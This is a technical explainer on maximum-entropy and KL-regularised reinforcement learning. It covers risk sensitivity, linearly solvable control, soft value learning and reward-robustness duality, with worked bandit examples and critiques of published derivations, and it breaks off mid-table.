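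Removing one or both penalties recovers more familiar problems. Bhole and colleagues remove the policy penalty by setting the reference policy equal to the policy being optimised, so that the divergence is always zero. They remove the risk attitude by forcing τ to equal p. Letting α or θ go to zero gives the same recursions.

We can compare the cases using a safe action and a gamble. The safe action gives a reward of 1, and the gamble gives 3.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, for a mean of 1.5. The last column of the table uses a uniform reference policy, α = 1 and θ = −1 wherever these apply.

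| Case | V(s) | Q(s,a) | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | maxₐ Q(s,a) | r + E[V(s′)] | 100% |
| Risk-sensitive control | maxₐ Q(s,a) | r + (1/θ) log E[exp(θV(s′))] | 0% |
| Soft-policy control | α log Σₐ π0 exp(Q/α) | r + E[V(s′)] | 62% |
| Both | α log Σₐ π0 exp(Q/α) | r + (1/θ) log E[exp(θV(s′))] | 30% |

In this example, θ determines which action the agent prefers and α determines how consistently it acts on that preference. With soft-policy control, the chance of gambling is above 50% for every α because the gamble has the higher Q-value, so changing α can't reverse the preference as a negative θ can. With both penalties, the chance is below 50% for every α once θ is below about −0.26, because the certainty equivalent of the gamble is then less than 1.

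*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) also combines a KL-penalised policy with an imaginary optimist or pessimist, but this imaginary player alters the agent's beliefs about which model of the environment is correct. The scheme still takes an ordinary average over the chance outcomes within each model.

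A bet that pays 3 on heads and −1 on tails shows the difference. If the agent knows that the coin is fair, the method of Grau-Moya and colleagues values the bet at 1 for any degree of pessimism. If the agent thinks that the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the value is −0.325 when the pessimism parameter is −1. An entropic-risk agent with θ = −1 would value the bet at −0.325 in both situations. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that an agent that collects unlimited data settles on the true model, if that model is among those it considers. Pessimism then no longer affects the agent's valuations, whereas an entropic-risk agent remains averse to chance however much it learns. Their method reduces to ordinary Bayesian planning when both the policy penalty and the pessimism vanish, and to worst-case planning when the pessimism becomes infinite.

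### What happens when the reference policy keeps moving

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy has a permanent effect on behaviour. Bhole and colleagues show that this effect disappears if the designer solves the problem repeatedly, using each solution as the next reference policy, but the agent's attitude to risk remains.

Let J(π) be the score of a policy without the policy penalty, with or without a risk attitude, and let πₖ be the reference in round k. The penalised score of any policy is at most J(π), because the penalty is never negative, and the two scores are equal when π = πₖ. The next policy, πₖ₊₁, maximises the penalised score, so

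J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ penalised score of πₖ₊₁ ≥ penalised score of πₖ = J(πₖ)

Therefore, no round lowers the unpenalised score. The argument also works for a risk-averse agent, because subtracting a penalty at every τ cannot raise the minimum over τ.

With a single decision, the solution after k rounds is proportional to π0(a) exp(kQ(a)/α). One round at a temperature of α/k would give the same policy, so the policy becomes steadily more deterministic as k grows. In the example above, the chance of gambling under soft-policy control rises from 62% after one round to 92% after five and 99% after ten. With both penalties, it falls from 30% to 1.6% and then to 0.03%. Soft-policy control therefore approaches the choice of ordinary control, while control with both penalties approaches that of risk-sensitive control. The temperature only affects how many rounds this takes.

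The agent keeps its risk attitude because the true transition probabilities remain the reference for τ in every round. If the designer also replaced them with the imagined ones each round, the exponent in this one-step example would grow to kθ, and a risk-averse agent would eventually plan for the worst possible outcome.

This argument guarantees steady improvement but doesn't guarantee reaching the best policy. For example, if the first reference policy never takes a certain action, no later policy will take it either. Bhole and colleagues credit Rawlik and colleagues with a 2012 proof of convergence for ordinary control. The result also helps distinguish two uses of KL penalties that are easy to confuse. Penalizing moves away from the previous policy limits the size of each update, while penalizing moves away from a fixed policy changes the agent's objective.

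### Risk and entropy in one algorithm

In *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence*, Ito and Kashima reach almost the same recursions from a different starting point. They begin with a target distribution over whole episodes, in which the probability of an episode is proportional to its probability under the true dynamics, with uniformly random actions, times the exponential of its total reward. They then look for the policy whose own distribution of episodes is closest to this target. If KL divergence measures closeness, the answer is the MaxEnt policy with α = 1. They replace it with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a special case. For two distributions P₁ and P₂, the Rényi divergence of order 1 + η is

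(1/η) log E_P₁[(P₁/P₂)^η]

KL divergence is the plain average of log(P₁/P₂). The Rényi version applies the formula for a certainty equivalent to that same quantity, with η as the exponent, which is how a risk parameter enters. The transition probabilities are the same in both distributions, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains, after setting θ = −η to convert from costs to rewards, is to maximise

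(1/θ) log E[exp(θ Σ (r(s,a) − log π(a|s)))]

The sum runs over the steps of an episode. This expression is the entropic certainty equivalent of the return plus a bonus of −log π(a|s) for each action. The average of the bonus is the entropy. The method requires η > −1, so θ must be below 1. A risk-averse agent can have any negative θ.

The exponential in this objective covers the agent's own random choices as well as the environment's. One might expect this to make a risk-averse agent avoid randomising, as it does under an ordinary entropic-risk objective. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* derives a formula for improving a random policy under such an objective, in which the exponential distorts both the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities.

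For the policy that Ito and Kashima derive, the problem does not arise. The policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) equals V(s) whichever action the agent happens to take. Rare actions have lower Q-values but earn a larger bonus, and the two effects cancel exactly. The agent's randomness therefore adds no variation for the risk parameter to act on, and the recursions are

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/θ) log E[exp(θV(s′))]

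With a fixed set of actions and a fixed number of steps, these recursions are the same as those of Bhole and colleagues for α = 1 and a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant in the values.

One drawback of this objective is that −log π(a|s) no longer averages to the entropy, because it is inside an exponential. Ito and Kashima therefore also study a version that uses Rényi entropy as the bonus. The best policy is still proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), but the value becomes (1/(1+θ)) log Σₐ exp((1+θ)Q(s,a)). The Q-values at earlier steps depend on this value, so the two versions can lead to different behaviour.

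The practical result is a modified soft actor-critic. The standard algorithm trains its value estimates on single sampled transitions, which would introduce bias with a risk parameter because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. Ito and Kashima avoid this by first transforming each estimated cost v into (exp(ηv) − 1)/η, which removes the logarithm and lets single samples give unbiased gradient estimates. As η goes to zero, the transformed cost approaches v, and the training objectives become those of ordinary soft actor-critic. A second method, which improves the policy directly from sampled episodes, likewise reduces to its entropy-regularised, risk-neutral counterpart.

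Ito and Kashima tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that the agent has to swing up and balance. They trained policies on a pendulum of length 1.0, then ran them on lengths of 1.25 and 1.5 without further training. Performance during training was similar for all values of η, but the more risk-averse policies performed better on the longer pendulums. At η = 0.02 the distribution of costs hardly changed, while ordinary soft actor-critic developed a second cluster of high-cost episodes at length 1.5. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison used one selected policy for each value of η. Training also failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03. The exponentials become numerically unstable at a point that depends on the scale of the costs, which Ito and Kashima describe as a general problem with exponential-utility methods.

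## When do the two become the same problem?

The value of a KL-regularised agent is exactly an entropic certainty equivalent when nothing in the environment is random, or when the agent can change the odds of chance events by accepting a KL penalty. In both cases, the certainty equivalent is risk-seeking and is computed from the returns the agent would get by following its reference policy. In other cases, the formula overstates how much the agent can gain from luck.

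### When nothing in the environment is random

In a deterministic environment each action leads to a single next state s′, so the KL-regularised backup becomes

V(s) = α log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/α)

Dividing by α and taking the exponential of both sides gives

exp(V(s)/α) = Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/α) exp(V(s′)/α)

The last factor has the same form as the left side, one step later, so we can substitute the formula into itself until the episode ends. The reward factors multiply to the exponential of the return G, and the factors π0(a|s) multiply to the probability of the whole trajectory under the reference policy. The result is

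V(s) = α log E_π0[exp(G/α)]

which is the entropic certainty equivalent of the return with θ = 1/α. Since α is positive, so is θ, and the certainty equivalent is risk-seeking.

The expectation is over trajectories of the reference policy, but the agent follows a different policy. In the earlier choice between rewards of 3 and −1, with α = 1, the value of 2.325 is the certainty equivalent of picking at random, although the agent picks 3 with probability 0.98. The return of the agent's own policy has a certainty equivalent of 2.98 at θ = 1. An agent maximising this certainty equivalent would always pick 3. If chance decides between 3 and −1 with equal probability, the KL-regularised agent has no choice to make and its value is 1.

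A two-step example shows how this affects behaviour. The agent can go right and receive 2, or go left to a room with two doors, which pay 3 and −1. The reference policy is uniform at both steps and α is 1. If the agent picks the door, the room on the left is worth 2.325, and the value at the start is log((e^2.325 + e²)/2), or 2.18. Averaging over the three trajectories gives the same answer:

log(¼e³ + ¼e⁻¹ + ½e²) = 2.18

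Now suppose a coin flip picks the door. The room on the left is then worth only 1, so the value at the start falls to 1.62 and the agent goes left 27% of the time instead of 58%. The reference policy still produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities, so the trajectory formula still gives 2.18, as if the agent controlled the coin flip.

The error is always in this direction. Where chance picks the next state, the correct backup uses the mean E[V(s′)], and the trajectory formula replaces it with α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]. The exponential function is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

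E[exp(V(s′)/α)] ≥ exp(E[V(s′)]/α)

and therefore the replacement is at least as large as the mean. They are equal only if every possible next state has the same value. Overstatements at different steps cannot cancel, because a higher value at one step never lowers the value at an earlier step. When next-state values vary little compared with α, each chance event adds roughly their variance divided by 2α, so the error grows as the temperature falls.

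The MaxEnt version of the formula, V(s) = α log Σ exp(G/α), sums over trajectories instead of averaging over them, and the same inequality applies to it.

A second equivalence holds in deterministic environments, where giving a KL-regularised agent an attitude to risk does not change its behaviour. Bhole and colleagues explain that the imaginary player who alters the transitions can only use those that are possible in the real environment, and here each action has just one. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* proves a matching result for its own objective, which combines a risk parameter with a bonus for random actions. In a deterministic system, the ordinary MaxEnt policy is optimal for every permitted value of the risk parameter. Ito and Kashima call this nontrivial because the agent's random choices still make the outcome vary. The result holds because less rewarding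 actions earn a larger bonus, which produces the cancellation described earlier.

Neither equivalence makes a MaxEnt agent behave like an ordinary entropic-risk agent, which has no reason to randomise.

### Paying to change the odds

In some control problems the agent chooses transition probabilities directly. Bhole and colleagues trace this idea to Emanuel Todorov's linearly solvable Markov decision problems, from 2006. Left alone, the system moves from state s to s′ with probability p(s′|s), known as its passive dynamics. The agent can substitute other probabilities u(s′|s) at a price of α KL(u‖p), and it earns a reward r(s) in each state. Applying the variational formula to the choice of u gives

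V(s) = r(s) + α log Σ p(s′|s) exp(V(s′)/α)

With z(s) = exp(V(s)/α), this becomes

z(s) = exp(r(s)/α) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

The equation is linear in z, so solving it doesn't require searching for the best action in each state. The optimal u(s′|s) is proportional to p(s′|s) z(s′).

Averaging exponentials over next states is correct here because the agent sets their probabilities. If the passive system flips a fair coin between 3 and −1, an agent with α = 1 changes the odds so that it gets the 3 in 98.2% of flips, whereas the risk-seeking gambler described earlier only imagines those odds and still flips a fair coin.

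Todorov's problem in effect has a deterministic environment. If we treat each possible next state as an action and the passive dynamics as the reference policy, we get the equations of the previous section.

Hilbert Kappen's path-integral control, from 2005, is a related continuous-time method in which the agent pushes a system that random noise also disturbs. If the noise in one short step is normally distributed with variance σ², shifting its mean by u produces a KL divergence of u²/(2σ²). The KL penalty therefore grows with the square of the push, and is smaller where there is more noise. The value is again α log E[exp(G/α)], with the average now over trajectories of the uncontrolled system. A program can estimate it by running the system forward many times without control. Bhole and colleagues point out that this avoids working backwards through the states and is easy to run in parallel.

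A few rare trajectories can dominate the average. Suppose the uncontrolled system earns 10 once in 1,000 runs and nothing otherwise. With α = 1 its value is 3.14, but about 90% of the time a sample of 100 runs will contain no success and give an estimate of 0.

The formulas also assume that the agent can change the transition probabilities however it likes, in exchange for a penalty. Ito and Kashima object to this assumption in a related method because it doesn't hold in general. An investor can choose which shares to hold but can't make their prices rise by accepting a penalty, so Todorov's equation would overstate the value of the investor's position, by Jensen's inequality. For deterministic systems, Ito and Kashima derive a linear equation for MaxEnt control without this assumption.

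### Equal weights on choice and chance

The two-penalty objective of Bhole and colleagues also leads to a linear equation, even though its agent can't alter the real odds. This happens when the penalties on the policy and on the imagined transitions have equal weights, so that θ = 1/α. The two backups then combine into

z(s) = Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/α) E[z(s′)]

where the expectation uses the true transition probabilities. Unrolling this equation gives α log E[exp(G/α)] over trajectories that combine the reference policy with the real environment. The trajectory formula, which overstates the value of an ordinary KL-regularised agent when chance matters, is exactly right for the equal-weights agent.

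The equal-weights agent is always risk-seeking, because α must be positive and θ is its inverse. In the two-step example with the coin flip, it goes left 58% of the time and earns 1.42 on average, compared with 1.73 for the ordinary KL-regularised agent. If the designer solves the problem ten times, using each solution as the next reference policy, the equal-weights agent ends up going left 96% of the time, while the ordinary agent almost never does.

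The reason to accept this attitude to risk is that a linear equation makes it easier to reuse solutions. Suppose the final reward R can be split so that

exp(R/α) = γ₁ exp(R₁/α) + γ₂ exp(R₂/α)

with positive weights γ₁ and γ₂. Bhole and colleagues prove that the z-values of the combined problem are then the sum of those for the two parts. The best policy is a mixture of the two component policies, and each component's weight is its share of z in the current state. A designer who has solved the problems of reaching door A and reaching door B can therefore build a policy for reaching either door without starting again, provided the other rewards and the reference policy are the same. Bhole and colleagues state that these properties require equal weights. In a deterministic environment θ has no effect, so there the requirement makes no difference.

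The equal-weights policy can also be read as a conditional probability. If each trajectory of the reference policy counts as a success with probability proportional to exp(G/α), the policy's probability of going left is the fraction of successful trajectories in which the agent went left. Conditioning on success does not distinguish good choices from good luck. In the example the fraction is 58%, because going left and winning the coin flip is the trajectory most likely to count as a success.

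Reversing the order of the distributions in a KL divergence switches between this policy and the ordinary one. Let p\* be the distribution over successful trajectories and p_π the distribution that policy π produces in the real environment. Minimising KL(p_π‖p\*) over π gives ordinary KL-regularised control, which is risk-neutral. Minimising KL(p\*‖p_π) gives the equal-weights policy, which is risk-seeking. The order matters because p\* makes winning the coin flip far more likely than it really is, and no policy can change the real odds in p_π. In a deterministic environment, some policy can match p\* exactly, so minimising either divergence gives the same policy.

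### Is MaxEnt RL a special case of an exponential criterion?

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2025) develop algorithms that maximise the entropic certainty equivalent of the return. In a remark that remains in the version accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*, they conclude that the MaxEnt objective is a special case of this criterion. They start from a correct duality and say that the step from it involves "heuristic assumptions", but the conclusion does not follow.

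Let ρ_π be the distribution of whole trajectories when the agent follows policy π in the real environment. For positive θ (their β), the variational formula gives

(1/θ) log E_ρπ[exp(θG)] = max over ρ of { E_ρ[G] − (1/θ) KL(ρ‖ρ_π) }

The agent chooses π, and an imaginary ally chooses ρ. The policy affects the right side only through the baseline ρ_π, which a corollary in the paper describes as the "current trajectory distribution". In the remark, Noorani and colleagues replace this baseline with a uniform distribution. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy, so up to a constant the right side becomes

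max over ρ of { E_ρ[G] + (1/θ) H(ρ) }

Once the baseline is uniform, the left side no longer depends on π, so the agent has nothing to optimise, even though this looks like the MaxEnt objective with α = 1/θ. The remaining maximisation is over ρ, which the ally chooses.

If an agent choosing between rewards of 3 and −1 picks 3 with probability q, the exponential criterion at θ = 1 is log(q e³ + (1 − q)e⁻¹), which is highest when q = 1. If the expectation is taken under a uniform baseline instead, the criterion is 2.325 for every q. A MaxEnt agent with α = 1 picks 3 with probability 0.98. No value of θ makes the exponential criterion higher at q = 0.98 than at q = 1, because a certain reward of 3 is better than any mixture of the two rewards for every attitude to risk.

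The entropy in the new formula is also different from the one in MaxEnt RL, because it covers whole trajectories. For a distribution that a policy can actually produce, it has three parts:

H(ρ_π) = H(starting state) + E[Σ H(π(·|s))] + E[Σ H(p(·|s,a))]

The sums run over the steps of an episode. MaxEnt RL rewards only the middle part, the randomness of the agent's actions. The last part is the randomness of the environment. Rewarding it too would have the same effect as the next-state entropy bonus discussed earlier. In the choice between a safe reward of 1 and a gamble on 3 or −1, the agent would gamble two thirds of the time instead of half.

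Even this assumes that ρ comes from a real policy, which the formula in the remark does not require. At θ = 1, its best distribution for the safe choice and the gamble puts 87% of the probability on winning the gamble, which no policy can achieve with a fair coin. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, the first and last parts of the trajectory entropy are zero, so the remark gives the right MaxEnt objective, though still not as a special case of the exponential criterion.

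The sign of θ matters too. The entropy bonus appears only when θ is positive, which Noorani and colleagues themselves describe as risk-seeking. For negative θ the ally becomes an opponent, and a uniform baseline leads to

min over ρ of { E_ρ[G] − (1/|θ|) H(ρ) }

up to a constant. The entropy is now part of the opponent's objective and gives the agent no reason to randomise.

Even if MaxEnt RL were the special case that the remark describes, the robustness guarantee for negative θ would not apply to it. For negative θ, Noorani and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of a good return when the test environment differs from the training environment by a limited KL divergence. For positive θ, their corresponding inequality is an upper bound on the probability of a high return, which offers no protection.

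Ito and Kashima criticise one such derivation, which recovers the MaxEnt objective by assuming that costs are uniformly distributed, because the assumption does not hold in general. Their own equivalence for deterministic systems does not need this assumption, because the risk-sensitive objective in their comparison already includes a bonus for random actions.

### The same mistake in code

A program can make this mistake by averaging exponentials over sampled next states as well as over actions. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, warn about it when they introduce a method for learning soft values from recorded experience. For samples x and an estimate h, the method minimises the average of

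exp((x − h)/α) − (x − h)/α − 1

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = α log E[exp(x/α)]. If the samples are the Q-values of recorded actions in a state, h is the KL-regularised soft value whose reference is the policy that collected the data. The program never has to estimate Q-values for actions missing from the data, a common source of error when an agent learns from a fixed dataset.

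The program also has to learn the Q-values, and it might seem natural to use the same loss for them. Each sample would then be r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state in the record. But s′ is a matter of chance, so the estimate would approach

α log E[exp((r + γV(s′))/α)]

which is a risk-seeking certainty equivalent. Garg and colleagues call this "over-optimism about dynamics". They avoid it by training Q with ordinary squared error, which is smallest at the plain average, and using the exponential loss only for V.

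The table shows what each loss would learn for a single action that pays 3 or −1 on a fair coin flip.

| Temperature α | Squared error | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.93 |

Lowering the temperature should bring a MaxEnt agent closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, but with the wrong loss it makes the agent more optimistic. A simple way to test for this error is to use a state with one action and a random payoff, where a correct implementation of MaxEnt or KL-regularised RL learns the mean payoff at every temperature.

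The exponential loss is safe for Q-values if each action has only one possible outcome, or if the program averages over next states before applying it. Garg and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version for deterministic environments, which trains a single Q-function with this loss. They use it to modify TD3, a standard algorithm without a separate value network, and test it on simulated robot tasks. The modified algorithm outperformed standard TD3 in all but one environment, even without TD3's usual correction for overestimated values. Simulated physics usually has little or no randomness, so this is weak evidence about how the simpler version would perform in a noisy environment. An environment can also appear random when the agent's observations leave out something that affects the outcome.

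Garg and colleagues also describe a way to obtain soft values that does involve chance. Suppose each action's reward includes independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side, and the agent sees the noise before taking the action with the highest total. Its average payoff is then α log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α), plus a constant if the noise does not average zero. For two actions each worth 0, with zero-mean noise and α = 1, this is log 2, or 0.69. The agent is risk-neutral and gains only because it can choose after seeing the noise, as in the earlier example of a draw that it could decline.

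A later version of the method keeps the safeguard against over-optimism and makes training more stable. In *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion*, Omura, Osa and colleagues (2024) found that learning could collapse when the temperature was low compared with the spread of the data, because the exponential produced very large updates. They replace the exponential with the first few terms of its series expansion. Stopping at the second-order term gives squared error, so V becomes the average Q-value under the policy that collected the data. Adding more terms moves V towards the soft value. They change only the loss for V and still train Q with squared error. On five simulated control tasks, with temperatures from 0.1 to 5, the original method often failed to learn at the lowest temperatures, while the new one remained stable.

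The same confusion can arise when a program trains a policy to imitate recorded actions and gives more weight to the successful ones. If the weight is exp(G/α), where G is the return the agent happened to get, lucky episodes dominate. In the two-step example with the coin flip and a uniform reference policy, the program would learn to go left 58% of the time, like the risk-seeking agent with equal weights. Garg and colleagues instead use exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α) when they learn from a fixed dataset. With this weight, the program would learn to go left 27% of the time, which is the correct KL-regularised policy, because Q is averaged over next states.

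## What does it mean that maximum-entropy RL solves robust problems?

A policy is *robust* if it does well in the worst case over a stated set of environments. The MaxEnt RL objective exactly equals the worst-case return over a particular set of reward functions, so maximizing it gives a policy that is robust over that set. For changes in transition probabilities, the known result is only a lower bound, and it requires training the agent on a different reward.

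### An adversary that changes the rewards

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe the reward result as a game. The agent commits to a policy, then an adversary picks a reward function from a limited set, called the *robust set*. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that for every policy that gives each action some probability, the lowest return the adversary can cause equals the policy's MaxEnt objective under the original rewards.

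A shorter proof comes from a forerunner, Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* In each state the adversary chooses a probability distribution q over actions and replaces r(s,a) with r(s,a) − α log q(a|s). (The paper uses α = 1.) The agent's average reward in that state becomes

E_π[r] + α H(π) + α KL(π‖q)

The adversary controls only the last term. That term is smallest when q = π, which leaves the MaxEnt objective. Changing the rewards does not change which states a policy visits, so the same argument applies to every step of an episode. The adversary has the same options against every policy, so the best MaxEnt policy also has the best worst-case return over this set.

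However, −log q(a|s) is never negative when the number of actions is finite, so every reward in the set is at least as high as the original. If there are two or more actions, the original reward function is not in the set. The adversary can therefore only choose the improvement that helps the agent least.

Subtracting α log n, where n is the number of actions, fixes this. The altered reward is then r(s,a) − α log(n q(a|s)), which equals the original reward when q is uniform. The worst case becomes the KL-regularised objective with a uniform reference policy. Ashlag and colleagues use this normalised form and give the adversary an extra budget ε. In a one-step problem, it can choose any rewards r̃ that satisfy

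α log[(1/n) Σₐ exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/α)] ≤ ε

and the worst-case return is

E_π[r] + α H(π) − α log n − ε

When a problem has several steps, the limit on the adversary's changes applies to their average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make larger changes in some states than in others.

The worst case is the MaxEnt objective minus ε, so the two are equal only when ε is zero. The 2021 theorem states that they are equal for some positive ε, and it also omits the factor 1/n. A fixed ε lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so it affects which reward functions the guarantee covers but not which policy is best.

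### A worked example with two arms

Both papers by Eysenbach and Levine use a two-armed bandit, a one-step problem in which arm 1 gives a reward of 2 and arm 2 gives a reward of 1. With α = 1, the MaxEnt policy pulls arm 1 with probability 0.73 and arm 2 with probability 0.27.

In the normalised form with ε = 0, the adversary's best reply is to lower arm 1's reward by 0.38 and raise arm 2's by 0.62. Both arms then give a reward of 1.62, which is the policy's worst-case return. An agent that always pulls arm 1 has a worst-case return of only 2 − log 2, or about 1.31. The adversary can approach this figure by making arm 2's reward extremely large, which doesn't help the agent because it never pulls that arm. An agent that pulls each arm half the time has a worst-case return of 1.5, which occurs when the adversary leaves the rewards unchanged.

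In the form without the factor 1/n, the adversary levels the arms at 2.31, and always pulling arm 1 guarantees 2. The difference between the policies is the same, but both arms now pay more than they originally did. (The formula that Ashlag and colleagues print for the worst-case reward also gives 2.31, because it lacks the α log n term. Their formula for the worst-case return includes the term and gives 1.62.)

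The temperature α determines how much the adversary can change the rewards. When ε = 0, the adversary can lower a single arm's reward by at most α log 2.

| Temperature α | MaxEnt policy's chance of pulling arm 1 | Its worst-case return | Worst-case return of always pulling arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 52% | 1.51 | −4.93 |

A higher temperature therefore protects against more reward functions but guarantees a lower return. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine found the opposite about the set of reward functions and were surprised that raising the temperature made it smaller. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, obtain the expected result by using a KL divergence instead of entropy. Leaving out the factor 1/n is equivalent to giving the adversary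 a negative budget of −α log n, which becomes more restrictive as α rises.

With ε = 0, the adversary cannot lower one reward without raising another. Suppose the designer overestimated arm 1, whose true reward is 1.5, and was right that arm 2's is 1. This reward function is outside the set, and the MaxEnt policy earns 1.37 on it, less than the 1.62 guaranteed inside the set. A budget of ε = 0.28 is just enough to include it, but the guarantee falls to 1.34. Always pulling arm 1 would earn 1.5 on this reward function, so a policy with a better worst case over the set can still earn less on some reward functions in it.

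### Other regularisers also correspond to adversaries

This duality between regularisation and reward robustness is not special to entropy. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a version for any objective that is a concave function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, under a mild continuity condition. This covers policy entropy, other measures of randomness, and imitation of an expert. Their adversary pays a price for altering the rewards instead of choosing from a fixed set. The best regularised score equals the minimum, over all altered reward functions, of

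best achievable return under the altered rewards + price of the alteration

For policy entropy in a one-step problem, the penalty for changing the rewards from r to r̃ is α times the average of exp((r − r̃)/α) − 1 over actions. In the bandit with α = 1, leaving the rewards alone gives a total of 2, because the agent's best return is 2 and the penalty is zero. Lowering both arms by 1 reduces the best return to 1 but adds a penalty of 1.72, for a total of 2.72. Setting both arms to 1.62 gives a penalty of zero, because the negative term for raising arm 2 cancels the positive term for lowering arm 1. The total is then 1.62, the lowest possible.

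Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's reward function. This is a weaker property than it sounds. Under a further technical condition that holds for policy entropy, the adversary's rewards have the form

r\*(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where γ is the discount factor. Adding the discounted value of the next state gives V(s) for every action, so all actions are equally good and every policy is optimal. When both arms pay 1.62, an agent that always pulls arm 2 does as well as the MaxEnt agent. The MaxEnt policy is special because of what happens if the adversary can reply to the agent's choice. Against a more predictable policy, the adversary could choose rewards that pay less than 1.62 on average.

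Brekelmans and colleagues work out the adversary's reply for KL penalties with any reference policy π0, and for a broader family of divergences. With a KL penalty, the adversary lowers the reward of action a by α log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)), so reward falls for actions the agent takes more often than the reference policy does and rises for those it takes less often. For the optimal policy, this reduction equals the action's *advantage*, Q(s,a) − V(s), which again leaves the agent indifferent between actions.

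The reference policy also limits how much reward the adversary can subtract from each action. With no extra budget, the limit is α log(1/π0(a|s)), because the average of exp((r − r̃)/α) under π0 cannot exceed 1. If α = 1, an action the reference policy takes half the time can lose at most 0.69, and one it takes 1% of the time can lose up to 4.6. A KL-regularised agent is therefore better protected against errors that overvalue actions the reference policy rarely takes.

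### Choosing a reward to fit the uncertainty

These results start from a reward function and describe what the MaxEnt policy is robust to. A designer usually starts from a set of possible rewards and wants a policy that is robust to them. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any set of reward functions, there is some reward for which the MaxEnt policy has the best worst-case return over the set. With α = 1, this reward is log π\*(a|s), where π\* is the robust policy. They acknowledge that finding this reward requires solving the robust problem first. They also describe an approximate method that searches for a reward whose robust set contains the designer's set, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case return.

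In one case considered in the 2019 paper, the right reward is known in advance. An agent has to complete a task but does not know which outcome counts as success, and it keeps trying until it succeeds. Suppose a prize is behind door A with probability 0.8 and behind door B with probability 0.2. If the agent opens A with probability π(A) on each attempt, the expected number of attempts is

0.8/π(A) + 0.2/π(B)

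The average number of attempts is smallest when the agent opens A and B with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It then opens A two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that always opened A would never find the prize if it was behind B. MaxEnt RL with α = 1 produces the best policy if the reward for each door is half the logarithm of the probability that it hides the prize.

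Randomising helps here because the agent uses the same policy on every attempt and does not learn from failure. An agent that remembered opening A would try B next and need only 1.2 attempts on average. The result also depends on the special reward. With a reward of 1 for finding the prize and 0 otherwise, a MaxEnt agent with temperature α = 1 would open A 65% of the time, and this percentage would change with α.

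### Changed dynamics and the pessimistic reward

The second main theorem in the 2021 paper, Theorem 4.2, concerns changes in the transition probabilities, also called the *dynamics*. It assumes that all rewards are positive, that episodes last T steps and that α = 1. The designer trains the agent with the MaxEnt objective on a "pessimistic" reward:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(p(·|s,a))

The last term is the entropy of the next state, which measures how unpredictable the environment is after action a. The theorem gives a lower bound on performance under the original reward r when the dynamics change from p to some p̃ in a robust set.

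The proof begins by comparing the two environments. Writing the average return under p̃ as a reweighted average under p, and then applying Jensen's inequality twice, gives

log E_p̃[G] ≥ log T + E_p[(1/T) Σ log r(s,a)] − E_p[Σ KL(p‖p̃)]

where the sums run over the steps of an episode. The first two terms on the right depend only on the training environment, and the third is the cost of the change in dynamics.

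The next step limits this cost. In each state, Eysenbach and Levine add up the ratio p(s′|s,a)/p̃(s′|s,a) over all actions and next states and take the logarithm. They require the expected sum of these logarithms over an episode to be at most ε. The duality between entropy and log-sum-exp then shows that the total KL divergence is at most ε minus the entropy of the agent's actions and of the next states. Substituting this into the inequality produces the MaxEnt objective:

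log E_p̃[G] ≥ log T + (MaxEnt objective for r̄ under p) − ε

The published theorem omits the final −ε, and without it the bound can fail. Suppose an episode has one step, two actions that each earn 1, and only one possible next state. An agent that picks each action half the time always earns 1 and has a MaxEnt score of 1.69, both below the published formula's lower bound of 2. The robust set includes the unchanged dynamics only if ε is at least log 2, and restoring the −ε term with ε = log 2 corrects the bound to 1. Ashlag and colleagues subtract ε in a similar bound.

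The omission affects how to read a lemma in the same paper, which states that ε is at least the total entropy of the policy's actions. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that designers can enlarge the robust set by raising the temperature. But a larger ε also lowers the guaranteed return. If ε increases one for one with the policy's entropy, subtracting ε cancels the entropy bonus in the bound.

### Where the caution comes from

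Training on log r makes an agent cautious because a loss lowers the logarithm more than an equal gain raises it. Eysenbach and Levine note that earlier work on risk-averse policies used the same transformation. Suppose an agent picks one of two routes in the first step, with the same immediate reward for either, and collects a second reward in the next step. The safe route then pays 4, and the risky route pays 1 or 9 with equal probability, for a mean of 5. Getting 1 instead of 4 lowers log r by 1.39, while getting 9 instead of 4 raises it by only 0.81.

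The table shows how often a MaxEnt agent with α = 1 takes the risky route under different training rewards.

| Training reward | Chance of taking the risky route |
|---|---|
| r | 73% |
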